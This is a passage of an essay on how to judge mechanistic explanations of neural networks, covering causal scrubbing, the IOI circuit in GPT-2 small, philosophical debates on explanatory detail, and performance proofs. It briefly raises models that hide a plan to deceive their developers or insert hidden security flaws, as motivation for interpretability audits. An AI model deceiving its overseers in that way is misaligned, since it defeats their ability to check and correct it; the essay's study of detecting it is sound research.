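Wang and colleagues tested a claim about what information a component carries. They proposed that the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads pass on the position of the first "John" and not the name. If so, replacing these heads' outputs with those from a prompt that has another repeated name in the same position should not affect the logit difference, but using outputs from a prompt with different position information should lower it substantially. They compared each effect with the fall in logit difference from replacing the S-Inhibition Heads' output. Changing the name produced a fall less than 8% as large, and changing the position produced one at least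 88% as large. Knocking out the heads could not have distinguished the two possibilities, because it would have removed both kinds of information.

Causal scrubbing extends this idea to a whole explanation. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed it in 2022. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. For each part of the network, the researcher states what information its output carries, according to the explanation.
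2. Working back from the final output, a program replaces each part's output with its output on another prompt, chosen at random from those where this information is the same.
3. Parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant can receive their output from any prompt.
4. The researcher compares the scrubbed network's average performance with the original's.

If the explanation is right, scrubbing should hardly change the model's performance. Suppose someone claims that the S-Inhibition Heads carry only the position of the repeated name. Scrubbing could then replace their output on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with their output on "When Anna and Peter went to the park, Peter gave a ball to", because the repeated name is the second of the two names in both sentences. But the heads also send the name itself, which would now be Peter instead of John, so performance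 should fall somewhat, showing that the claim left something out.

Causal abstraction, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2021, starts from an algorithm and matches each of its variables to a place in the network. The researcher copies the activation at that place from one prompt into a run on another, makes the same change to the variable in the algorithm, and checks whether both give the same new answer. Suppose the variable is the position of the repeated name, and the algorithm outputs the name in the other position. In the prompt about Mary and John, the variable is 2, so the answer is Mary. In "When Anna and Peter went to the park, Anna gave a ball to", the variable is 1. Setting it to 1 in the first case changes the algorithm's answer to John, and copying the matching activation from the second prompt into the first should change the network's answer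 to John too. This prediction is more specific than the claim that performance will be preserved. Williams and colleagues welcome the approach because it formalises the idea that high-level and low-level descriptions of one network can serve different explanatory goals.

Causal scrubbing is usually judged by an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they can in a faithfulness score. It also favours vague explanations. If a researcher says that a head carries everything about the prompt, the only permitted replacement comes from an identical prompt, so the claim cannot fail the test. Passing is therefore stronger evidence when the explanation allows a wide range of replacements.

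Scrubbing also gives the same score to two descriptions that sort the prompts in the same way. On ordinary IOI prompts, for example, describing a head as carrying "the repeated name" permits exactly the same replacements as describing it as carrying "the subject of the last clause". Causal abstraction has the same difficulty. With either method, researchers need other prompts, such as those where both names occur twice, to distinguish the two descriptions.

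Another problem for causal abstraction is deciding where in the network to look for each variable. A variable may correspond to a single head, a direction in the vector space, or some complicated function of many activations. If the activations at one layer still contain all the information in the prompt, any variable that can be calculated from the prompt will match some function of those activations. Researchers who allow every such function could credit the network with an algorithm it doesn't use, so they have to restrict the search and justify the restriction. Méloux and colleagues found that, even in very small networks, looking for places that match a given algorithm did not lead to a unique explanation.

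Another test Rabiza describes is to rebuild the mechanism from its description. Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They sorted the neurons in its first five layers into families and worked out how simple line detectors combine into curve detectors. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow that description. On the same artificial images, the hand-built curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones.

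A working copy alone is only a how-possibly model, because a different arrangement might have responded the same way. This one has better support because Cammarata and colleagues based it on the connections they traced in the trained network. Rebuilding also leaves little room for filler terms such as "inhibits", because each weight needs a numerical value. But Rabiza notes that this work covered a family of ten neurons in a network with over five million parameters, and he suspects that small, local mechanisms may be the best this approach can offer.

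Building an IOI circuit by hand would be a demanding test of Wang and colleagues' explanation. The builder would have to decide what the MLPs should do and choose weights that make an S-Inhibition Head attend to the second "John".

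## Whether more detail makes a mechanistic explanation better

The gaps in the IOI circuit are a reason to want more detail about some of its heads, but not every detail. A printout of GPT-2 small's weights leaves nothing out, yet a reader would learn less from it than from Wang and colleagues' seven classes of heads. Some philosophers think the mechanistic account of explanation implies that the printout is the better explanation, and that the account is therefore wrong.

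### The charge

Their argument runs as follows.

1. Mechanists hold that a model is complete only if it describes everything about the mechanism.
2. So adding accurate detail always improves an incomplete model.
3. Good scientists often leave out accurate detail, and their explanations are better for it.
4. So the mechanistic account is wrong.

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice made this charge in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). In the passage that Kohár quotes, they say mechanists believe that "the more accurate and detailed that representation is, the more explanatory" the model will be. Arnon Levy complained in the same year that mechanists have no category for a model that deliberately leaves out detail.

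The first premise is not quite fair to Craver, whose ideally complete description covers only what is relevant to some aspect of the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* report that he denies that more details are always better and points out that scientists leave things out for legitimate pragmatic reasons. This concedes less than his critics want, because they think leaving out detail can make the explanation itself better, not just easier to use.

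### Three cases for leaving detail out

Clarke (2015), in *The explanatory virtue of abstracting away from idiosyncratic and messy detail*, argues that philosophers only appear to agree about the value of abstraction, because they have four different varieties of it in mind. The best-known arguments against the mechanists also involve different kinds of abstraction.

When water or oil flows slowly through a pipe, it moves fastest in the middle and slows towards the walls, and its speed follows the same curve whatever the fluid. A very crude computer model reproduces this curve. Its particles hop between points on a grid in one of six directions, and when they collide they change direction in ways that preserve their number and total momentum. No real fluid is made of such particles, but Batterman and Rice argue that the model still helps to explain the shared pattern, provided that a separate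 mathematical argument shows why the differences between fluids don't affect it. Adding the chemistry of water would make the model less useful, because it would no longer cover oil.

Levy and William Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, defend a more modest kind of abstraction. They describe patterns of connection that occur in many biological systems. In one pattern, X activates Y, and Z becomes active only when X and Y are both active. Suppose Y needs five minutes to build up. Z never responds if X is active for only two minutes, but responds after five if X is active for twenty. Anyone can work out from the connections and the delay that the pattern filters out brief signals, without knowing which molecules are involved. The AND, OR and ADDER gates that Chen and colleagues found in transformers are descriptions of the same sort.

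Mazviita Chirimuuta's case, in *Minimal Models and Canonical Neural Computations* (2014), concerns operations that nervous systems perform in many places by different physical means. One is normalisation, which divides a neuron's input by the total input to its neighbourhood. In simplified form:

response = own input / (constant + total input)

With a constant of 10, a neuron that receives an input of 10 while its neighbours receive none responds at 10/20, or 0.5. If its neighbours receive a total of 30, its response falls to 10/50, or 0.2. Chirimuuta argues that so many neural systems normalise because doing so encodes information efficiently. The biophysics of any one system contributes little to that explanation.

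### Deleting what the outcome doesn't need

Michael Strevens agrees that explanations should omit detail, and offers a procedure for deciding what to omit. As a review of his book *Depth* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains, he thinks a causal influence helps explain an event only if it made a difference to whether the event occurred. To find the difference-makers, one starts with a true causal description from which the event follows logically, then deletes or weakens parts of it as long as the event still follows.

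Suppose a window has broken, and the description is this (the numbers are invented):

- A red ball with a mass of 1 kg hit the window at 10 metres per second.
- The window was a pane of ordinary glass.
- A pane like that breaks if anything hits it with a momentum above 2 kg m/s.

An explanation of why the glass broke can omit the ball's colour. It can't simply omit the ball's mass and speed, but it can replace them with the weaker statement that the ball's momentum was above 2. It can also replace "ball" with "object". Strevens doesn't allow "an object hit the glass or an earthquake shook it", because he requires the final description to pick out a single kind of causal process.

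The procedure resembles circuit pruning, except that it deletes statements from a description instead of ablating components. Once the description no longer mentions a component, it must still entail the outcome no matter what that component does. Ablation tests only one replacement value, or a sample of them. The stricter standard of Hadad and colleagues, which lets parts outside the circuit take any value in a range, is closer to Strevens's requirement. His procedure would therefore not let us leave out the Negative Name Movers. They reduce the model's preference for "Mary", so the description has to say at least that their effect is not strong enough to change the outcome.

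Strevens's criterion also determines which backups are difference-makers. In the network with two parallel branches, we can delete either branch from the description and still derive the answer from the other. Strevens counts a factor as a difference-maker if it survives in at least one such reduced description, so both branches qualify. A wholly dormant backup doesn't, because to derive "Mary" from its activity, the description would have to state that the regular Name Movers were missing, which is false on an ordinary run.

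Bradley, in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, thinks that this whole tradition has misidentified the virtue. On Bradley's account, adding information always improves an explanation, and omitting detail is sometimes a way of adding it. The argument depends on dividing an explanation into a base, which states the conditions, and a link, which is a conditional that connects those conditions to the outcome. Bradley uses the example of a conductor who is annoyed because Bob coughed, although anyone's cough would have had the same effect:

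| | Less informative | More informative |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Someone coughed | Bob coughed |
| Link | If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed | If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed |

Naming Bob makes the base stronger but the link weaker, because a conditional with more requirements in its "if" clause applies to fewer situations. The best explanation therefore combines the detailed base with the general link. The same goes for the IOI circuit. "If the Name Movers attend mostly to one name, the network prefers that name" covers thousands of prompts, while a link that mentioned Mary would cover far fewer. But a description of one particular run should still specify that the name was Mary.

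This explains well why general links are valuable, but it is less convincing about the base. "Bob coughed and was wearing a green tie" is more informative than "Bob coughed", and Bradley can't exclude the tie as irrelevant because relevance plays no role in the account. Knowing about the tie may be good, since knowledge in general is good, but it doesn't help explain the conductor's annoyance. Strevens would remove both the tie and the detail that the person who coughed was Bob.

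### All and only the relevant factors

Craver and Kaplan answered the charge in *Are More Details Better?* (2020). They reject the first premise because they think a complete explanation includes only relevant factors. As Kohár quotes their definition, the "Salmon-complete" mechanism for a contrast consists of "all and only the factors constitutively relevant" to it. The term is named after Wesley Salmon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Salmon distinguished tracing an event's causal history from describing the internal mechanisms that account for its nature.

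They replace the second premise with a weaker principle. If one model contains more relevant details than another about the Salmon-complete mechanism for a contrast, it has more explanatory force for that contrast, other things being equal. Irrelevant details add no explanatory force. Miłkowski, a mechanist, had already argued in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* (2016) that explanatory models should contain only causally relevant detail, so they did not invent the restriction just to escape the charge.

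The reply works well for Levy and Bechtel's case. If the question is why Z ignores brief signals rather than responding to them, the connections and the delay are relevant and the identity of the molecules mostly isn't. The reply works less well for the fluids. Craver and Kaplan can say that the differences between water and oil are irrelevant to the shared pattern, but Batterman and Rice want to know why they are irrelevant, and the mathematical argument that answers this doesn't describe the parts of any fluid. A mechanist could reply that the crude model shares some relevant features with real fluids, such as conservation of momentum. Batterman and Rice don't think listing shared features is enough. Chirimuuta's question about efficient coding also seems to fall outside the definition, since it is about why a system has this kind of mechanism, not how the mechanism works.

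In Craver and Kaplan's definition, "all" and "only" roughly correspond to the circuit criteria of completeness and minimality. The definition has no separate clause for faithfulness, presumably because a set containing all the relevant factors would produce the behaviour anyway.

A circuit is a set of components, but the factors in a mechanism also include properties, activities and organisation. Each attention head in GPT-2 small has nearly 200,000 weights, which serve every task the head takes part in, so a circuit that includes the head includes much that is irrelevant to choosing Mary over John. If nobody knows what the head does for this task, the explanation also leaves out something relevant. A circuit could therefore pass the tests for completeness and minimality and still fail both halves of Craver and Kaplan's definition.

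The correspondence is also loose because the circuit criteria compare scores after knockouts. If two components outside the circuit always cancel each other, they don't affect those scores, even though each is relevant. The scores can also change because of a dormant backup that may be irrelevant to why the intact network preferred Mary on a given prompt. Wang and colleagues' version of minimality accepts a head that matters only after other heads have been knocked out.

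The principle about relevant details can conflict with faithfulness. The naive IOI circuit matches the network's average score more closely than the full circuit does, although it leaves out the Negative Name Movers, among other heads. If the omitted heads are relevant, as the Negative Name Movers certainly are, the full circuit explains more despite its worse faithfulness score. One could reply that other things aren't equal here, because the full circuit must still lack something that would balance the heads it adds. Either way, the faithfulness score doesn't measure explanatory force.

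Restricting completeness to relevant factors also turns much of the dispute into one about which factors are relevant. Bradley remarks that adding "relevant" achieves little, since nobody wants to omit relevant details. The definition specifies what a complete explanation contains but not how to find out whether we have one.

Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, proposes checking an explanation by building a mathematical model of the mechanism, using only the parts, properties and organisation the explanation describes, and simulating it. If the simulation produces the phenomenon, those ingredients are enough to build a mechanism that can produce it. If it doesn't, something is missing or wrong. A faithfulness test is similar, but it runs the circuit with the network's own weights, including everything about them that nobody has described. The hand-built curve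 detectors of Cammarata and colleagues come close to meeting Baetu's standard, but nobody has yet tested the IOI explanation against it.

But a successful simulation shows that the explanation contains enough detail, though not necessarily all of it. Like a faithfulness score, it can't reveal a second sub-circuit that does the same job, so researchers would have to combine simulation with knockouts.

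### Details further down

Even if only relevant details count, there may be far too many of them, which Kohár and Krickel call the "vertical" objection. For example, an ion channel is relevant to the action potential. The channel has its own mechanism, made of amino acids, and changing those can change the action potential. The same reasoning applies to the atoms that make up the amino acids. If relevance passes down from level to level, a description of the atoms always contains more relevant detail, and the original charge applies again.

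James Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance offers one way to decide when to stop adding lower-level detail. Lower-level details are irrelevant, given a higher-level description, if they make no further difference to the outcome once the higher-level facts are fixed. Some details in neural networks meet this condition exactly. Later components receive the sum of what an MLP's neurons write, so once we have specified that sum, it doesn't matter which neurons produced it. But in GPT-2 small the sum is a vector of 768 numbers, and most of the information in it may have nothing to do with Mary and John, so an explanation that leaves out the neurons can still include too much detail.

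Kohár and Krickel give a different answer, which *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?* (Krickel, de Bruin and Douw) summarises. An explanation has reached a low enough level when it identifies "crucial points of intervention", where one can produce the phenomenon with the least effort. Krickel and colleagues admit that this may depend on practical matters such as which experimental tools are available. In a neural network, software can change a single weight as easily as a whole layer, so the tools give no reason to stop at one level rather than another. One could measure effort by the number of changes instead, but that number depends on what counts as a single change.

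Their procedure for answering contrastive questions is more helpful. To explain why P happened rather than P′:

1. Identify the mechanism that produced P.
2. Identify the possible mechanisms that would produce P′.
3. Find the one among these that is most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between the two that all the mechanisms for P′ share.

This improves on the rule from Kohár's talk, which allowed a car's leather seats into the explanation of why it is moving rather than standing still. Step 3 removes the seats because the most similar stationary car has them too. Under the earlier rule, a dead engine and locked brakes were competing answers. Step 4 removes both differences because some stationary cars have working engines and others have unlocked brakes. It leaves a more abstract difference, such as whether anything keeps the wheels turning.

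Krickel and colleagues use the procedure to show that an abstract explanation can be complete as it stands. Their main example is a 2017 study of Alzheimer's disease by Yu and colleagues, who measured brain activity in 90 regions and five frequency bands. They calculated how well connected each region was across all the bands together. The regions that are best connected in healthy people were the most disrupted in patients, and patients with less well-connected hubs had lower cognitive scores. One could replace "loss of connectivity in the hubs" with a list of every connection in every patient's brain, but the list would differ from patient to patient and wouldn't explain their shared decline any better. The phrase is therefore not a filler term. (The evidence is only correlational so far, as Krickel and colleagues acknowledge.)

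Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini reached a compatible conclusion in *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016), arguing that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation involves abstraction because the phenomenon is usually general. To explain how GPT-2 small handles IOI prompts as a class, for example, we have to leave out whatever is peculiar to the prompt about Mary and John. We can defend the population-level account in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* in the same way. It describes the direction that a group of "reader" heads share, and describing every head separately might add nothing relevant to why the model prefers one label to another.

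However, the fourth step can leave an uninformative answer. GPT-2 small could arrive at "John" in many ways. Its Name Movers could attend to John, an MLP could raise John's logit directly, or the backups could outweigh everything else. These mechanisms need share only a final vector that gives John the higher logit, and saying so just restates the contrast. To get an informative answer, researchers have to limit the mechanisms they consider at step 2. Resampling does this in effect, since it compares the actual run only with states that the network reaches on other prompts.

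### Which parts are the right ones

Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, makes the more basic complaint that mechanists have no rule for dividing a system into parts, which must be done before anyone can ask whether a description includes all the relevant ones. She starts from the textbook account of how a nerve cell passes on a signal, then constructs three bad models that are still accurate and mechanistic in form. The right-hand column of the table adds counterparts in a language model.

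| Error | Bad model of the nerve cell | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Cites a vibration of the membrane that accompanies the signal but has no effect on it | Cites information that is present in the vectors but that no later component uses |
| Carving | Divides the cell into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next | Uses parts made of half of one head and half of another |
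| Zooming | Describes the cell atom by atom | Describes the network weight by weight |

Ablation protects well against causation errors, because removing idle information has no effect. Carving and zooming errors are harder to catch. Craver proposed four tests for whether a part is real, but Franklin-Hall argues that a quarter of a neuron passes all of them.

- Scientists should be able to detect the part with several independent devices. Ordinary instruments can measure the properties of a quarter-neuron.
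- Manipulating it should change something else. Changing the state of one quarter changes the next.
- It should exist under normal conditions. Each quarter does.
- It should have a stable cluster of properties.

She thinks the stability test is the most promising. But the quarter-neuron passes if the test requires only some stability, and only basic physical particles pass if it requires the greatest possible stability, since proteins fall apart outside a narrow range of acidity. A compromise would require a part's properties to be stable wherever the behaviour of the whole system is stable. She argues that this fails too, because it can apply only to the properties that contribute to the behaviour, and a correctly described quarter-neuron has those properties.

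Craver and Kaplan might reply that the quarter-neuron model is uninformative rather than illegitimate. "The first quarter changes the state of the second" has less explanatory force than the textbook account because it contains fewer relevant details. That seems right about the model as Franklin-Hall presents it. But if someone filled in each quarter with everything that goes on inside it, the principle about relevant details would give a reason to object only to the irrelevant details, not to the boundaries between the quarters.

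The tests for circuits have the same limitation. Two of the three Name Mover heads in the IOI circuit are in layer 9, and each produces 64 numbers for every token before converting them into its output. We could regroup these numbers into two new parts, each with 32 numbers from one head and 32 from the other. A circuit with both new parts computes exactly what a circuit with both heads computes, so it gets the same faithfulness score. The new parts might well pass the minimality test too, since removing either would remove half of what the two heads contribute. Faithfulness, completeness and minimality measure a selection of parts, and researchers must decide beforehand what counts as a part.

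### Heads, neurons and features

Researchers have a reason to prefer heads to these mixed parts. A head uses one set of attention weights for all 64 of its numbers, so a description of a mixed part would need two sets. A similar reason applies to neurons in an MLP, because each applies its own nonlinear function to a single number. The architecture treats heads and neurons as separate units, but a given behaviour may not divide along the same lines.

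An invented example with two neurons, x and y, shows how it might not. When a name is due, the network activates the neurons at x = 2 and y = 1. When an object is due, it activates them at x = 1 and y = 2. Later components recover the two signals from the neurons by simple arithmetic:

name signal = (2x − y)/3

object signal = (2y − x)/3

| What the researcher does when a name is due | x | y | Name signal | Object signal |
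|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zeroes neuron x | 0 | 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| Zeroes neuron y | 2 | 0 | 4/3 | −2/3 |
| Removes the name feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron x is the more active of the two when a name is due, but zeroing it makes the later components behave as though an object were due. Both neurons affect both signals, so the circuits for the two signals would contain the same neurons. A circuit whose smallest unit was the whole MLP wouldn't distinguish the signals either. Features do distinguish them, because each signal is a single direction in the space of the two neurons. When both signals are present (x = 3, y = 3), a researcher can remove the name feature and leave the object signal intact, which isn't possible by zeroing whole neurons.

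Franklin-Hall treats zooming errors as a kind of carving error, but the example shows why the distinction can still matter in practice. Dividing the MLP into neurons adds detail without separating what is relevant to names from what is relevant to objects. To do that, researchers have to divide the MLP differently. Coarse parts may explain some of Li and Subramani's results, because when the nodes are heads and whole MLPs, two tasks that use different neurons in the same MLP will appear to share a component.

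It is an empirical question how often real networks mix signals in this way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* claims in its title that circuits made of neurons can be compact, which would make features less necessary. Researchers usually find features by training a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's activations imperfectly. A circuit made only of features therefore omits whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which the network may use. A researcher can keep this remainder as an extra part of the circuit, but nobody can interpret it.

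The choice of unit also affects what "minimal" means, because counts of parts can be compared only between circuits made of the same kind of part. In GPT-2 small, a head has 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights and a neuron has 2 × 768 = 1,536, ignoring biases. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit therefore have as many weights as 3,328 neurons. A circuit of 1,000 neurons has far more parts than the IOI circuit but less than a third as many weights.

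Researchers have chosen to study heads rather than neurons partly for convenience. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, so a single pruning pass over the neurons takes 256 times as many checks. That is a legitimate reason to start with heads, but it isn't evidence that heads give the better explanation.

Craver and Kaplan's principle suggests a partial rule. Dividing a part is worthwhile as long as this can separate what is relevant to the contrast from what isn't. The rule favours dividing the S-Inhibition Heads, because a list of heads doesn't show that their signal for position matters more to the choice between Mary and John than their signal for the name.

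But the rule depends on the question. Suppose someone plans to delete the three Name Movers and wants to know why GPT-2 small would still answer "Mary" rather than "John". The explanation then has to mention heads, since heads are being deleted, and say which of the remaining ones take over. An account that described only the direction in which the network represents "Mary" would leave this out, even if it better explained an ordinary run.

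## How much of a behaviour a circuit must account for

After choosing a contrast and a unit, researchers must still decide how much of the behaviour a circuit has to account for. They can require a minimum score or a mathematical guarantee about the network's performance. Alternatively, they can require only that the explanation be good enough for a particular use, or better than rival explanations. The same circuit can meet one of these standards and fail another.

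### A minimum share of the score

A minimum score is the easiest standard to apply. If researchers fix the number in advance, it is also harder for them to talk themselves into believing an attractive story. But it is tempting to read "87% of the logit difference" as "87% of the mechanism", and these are different things. Suppose that on one IOI prompt the network and the 26-head circuit have exactly their average logit differences, 3.56 and 3.10. The circuit's share depends on how we express the preference for Mary over John:

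| Measure | Network | Circuit | Circuit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.56 | 3.10 | 87% |
| Odds of Mary over John | 35 to 1 | 22 to 1 | 63% |
| Probability of Mary, out of the two names | 97.2% | 95.7% | 98% |

The heads are the same in every row. Shares of a score also don't add up as parts of a mechanism should. In the network with two parallel branches, each branch alone scores 100%.

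The same problem affects explanations of whole models. Greenblatt, Nanda and Shlegeris debated it in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), with Neel Nanda defending the field's progress and the other two sceptical. Their measure was based on loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. To score an explanation, researchers replace part of a model with whatever the explanation claims that part does, then calculate

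share explained = (baseline loss − loss with the explanation) / (baseline loss − model's loss)

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and an explanation of the whole model achieves 2.5 (the numbers are invented). The share explained depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Baseline loss | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| The model with everything ablated | 7.0 | 90% |
| Predictions from simple word statistics | 4.0 | 75% |
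| An older, smaller model | 2.5 | 0% |

Sceptics argue that an explanation of GPT-4 could get a high score by covering only what it shares with GPT-2 small, such as basic syntax, and nothing that makes GPT-4 more capable. Measured from mean ablation, GPT-2 small already gets most of the way to GPT-4's performance. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from simple word statistics, would do no better than GPT-3.5. He wanted about 99%, though he called this a rough calculation and said he should check the figures.

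Explanations at the time fell far short of that. One of the sceptics guessed that replacing a model's induction heads with code for strict induction would recover 10–20% of the loss. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying. An explanation of this head recovered 77% of its effect across general text, but a more specific version recovered only 30–40%.

Nanda doubted that an explanation needs to score anywhere near 99%. He thought GPT-4's advantage came mostly from a few crucial places where it is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, and an explanation might cover those places without a high overall score. He also thought the ablation itself might cause some of the lost performance. Greenblatt accepted that a low-scoring explanation might include the important parts, but replied that we can't tell from the score whether it does.

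An explanation can score highly overall and still miss an important part of the behaviour. For example, a model might beat its baseline by 5 points on each of 1,000 prompts. One explanation recovers 4.5 points on every prompt, or 90% of the total. Another recovers all 5 points on 990 prompts and nothing on the other ten, or 99% of the total. Only the second passes a 95% threshold. But if those ten are the prompts on which the model writes code with a hidden security flaw, the second explanation doesn't account for that behaviour at all.

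Raising the threshold also has a drawback. A commenter on the debate pointed out that, with existing methods, a circuit has to include a large fraction of the model to recover 99% of the loss. At that size, it may be no easier to understand than the full model.

### A guarantee about performance

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation by what it lets someone prove. The proof consists of a program that calculates a number b from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights are, b never exceeds the network's true accuracy. They measure the proof's length by the amount of arithmetic the program does. A good explanation allows a short proof of high accuracy.

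A proof must be short and its bound tight, because either one alone is possible without understanding the network. A short proof can show that accuracy is at least 0%, and running a small network on every input gives its exact accuracy. An explanation shortens the work by showing which cases the program can treat together. For the parts it leaves unexplained, the program has to assume the worst, so Gross and colleagues compare the proof to an ablation that gives those parts their most harmful values instead of their average ones.

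They tried this on 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs. The task was to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. According to their explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one) and copies whatever it attends to. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of inputs. The table shows how much of that accuracy different proofs could guarantee.

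| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The three-number proof relies on a fact about networks with this structure. For example, the network must be right on the input 7, 52, 30, 12 if it is right on every sequence made from the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others (such as 7, 52, 7, 12 and 30, 52, 30, 12). This makes the proof about four million times shorter than running the network on every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

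The two-number proofs use more of the explanation, including the fact that the head's attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number it attends to. The refinement splits some quantities into an average and a small deviation, which helps because the explanation shows that they barely vary with one of the inputs. Without this refinement, the guarantee falls by half while the proof stays about the same length. This is good evidence that the explanation contributes to the proof.

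Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare explanations. They trained 100 small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4% and took about a third of the time needed to run every input. The guarantee was close to 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for the rest, so the average is misleading. They inspected the networks with a 0% guarantee and found that many did depart from the explanation.

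An earlier explanation of such networks gave a guarantee of 0% every time, although its proponents had supported it with interventions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be right, and the results still seemed to support it. The interventions were therefore weak evidence for the explanation. But they caution that a guarantee of 0% is also weak evidence against an explanation. The earlier one described a real property of all 100 networks, and turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may be needlessly pessimistic.

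The main objection is that worst-case assumptions accumulate. If each of ten steps could make a signal up to 10% too large, the worst case is a signal 2.6 times its correct size (1.1¹⁰), even if the errors nearly always cancel in practice. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified several matrices in a single-layer network, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network cancel. If so, a correct account of how a large model does something might have no short proof.

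Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap when they extended the method to an MLP in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Their networks add two numbers modulo 59. They found that the neurons estimate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. The estimate was off by 3–5%, but their proof could guarantee only an upper bound of 48–70% on the error, depending on which of the network's four main frequencies they examined.

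A guarantee of accuracy also concerns whether answers are right, whereas a circuit is supposed to account for what the network does, including its mistakes. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit agrees with the network. Of the circuits that had passed under mean ablation, only 33% to 63% met their stricter standard for ablated parts, depending on the dataset. But their proofs aren't short, and the networks were small.

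Proofs don't remove the need for a threshold. Gross and colleagues can rank one explanation above another if it gives a tighter guarantee with a proof of the same length, but they have no rule for choosing between a guarantee of 95.3% with a longer proof and one of 70.2% with a shorter proof. The unproven 4.7% could also contain the rare cases that matter most.

### Adequacy for a purpose

Nanda's main reply to the sceptics in 2023 was that an explanation may be useful even if it covers only an important part, or the gist. He wanted researchers to study practical questions, such as why models refuse requests or why people can trick them into complying, and then use the answers to change what the models do. On this view, how much must be explained depends on how the explanation will be used. Nanda thought that proving a model safe by listing all its features, to show that none is deceptive,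 would need a standard like 99.9%.

The sceptics drew a similar distinction between finding one fault in a model and ruling out every fault, which requires an explanation to cover much more of the model. If an explanation leaves out most of a model's components, the omitted ones could contain a plan to deceive the model's developers, so a partial explanation is poor evidence that the model is safe. But it might be enough to find an input that makes the model misbehave, and anyone can confirm the result by running the model.

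In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) argues for trying to fully understand how neural networks work rather than settling for what is useful now. He gives two main reasons. First, understanding makes it easier to distinguish hypotheses that predict the same outward behaviour. He compares this to using a debugger to inspect a running program instead of adding print statements and guessing from the output. Second, future AI may differ greatly from current models, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

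Gao says nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but thinks researchers can still measure progress towards it. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests they can devise, so they can start with weaker tests and gradually make them harder. As an example of progress, he cites circuits of about six neurons and attention channels (a head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels) for behaviours he considers roughly as complex as IOI. These circuits come from specially trained sparse models, though, and he is only guessing that the techniques will extend to ordinary models.

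A commenter replied that full human understanding is unattainable because a model contains too much detail for a person to hold in mind. Looking up only the relevant details doesn't avoid the problem, since a perfect answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. Ambitious researchers could settle for answers that are probably right, but the commenter thinks even this is hard because of self-repair and attention heads that make the right answer less likely. The commenter also finds it unclear why a programme that settles for probable answers should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic.

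Gao's argument still exposes a weakness in the pragmatic standard, which is that success at one task may not carry over to the next. The IOI circuit shows this on a small scale. Wang and colleagues used their explanation to design the prompts in which an extra sentence repeats Mary's name. The repetition weakens the network's preference for her but doesn't remove it:

| Prompts | Average logit difference | Probability of Mary | John scores higher |
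|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The explanation passes this test if the purpose is to predict which change will cause more errors, but it is less good at predicting how many. If the network simply discarded every repeated name, it would treat both names alike, and we would expect it to choose John about half the time. It still chose Mary on more than three quarters of the prompts, so something else must favour her. Wang and colleagues did not identify what, and left the circuit's behaviour on these prompts for others to study.

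Repairing the errors would require that missing account, because the repairer would have to know which signal to strengthen or weaken. An audit would require even more, because Zhang and colleagues found that some of the network's errors on ordinary prompts depend on which object is being given. An auditor relying on the three-step procedure would have no reason to vary the object.

Even the successful prediction is only modest evidence that the circuit is useful, since, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, someone could have found the confusing prompts without it given enough effort. The sceptics in the 2023 debate insisted on this kind of comparison with other methods. For detecting deception, for instance, they expected a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to work better than reverse engineering. Such a classifier could be very useful without explaining anything, so being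 useful isn't enough to make something an explanation.

### Beating the rivals

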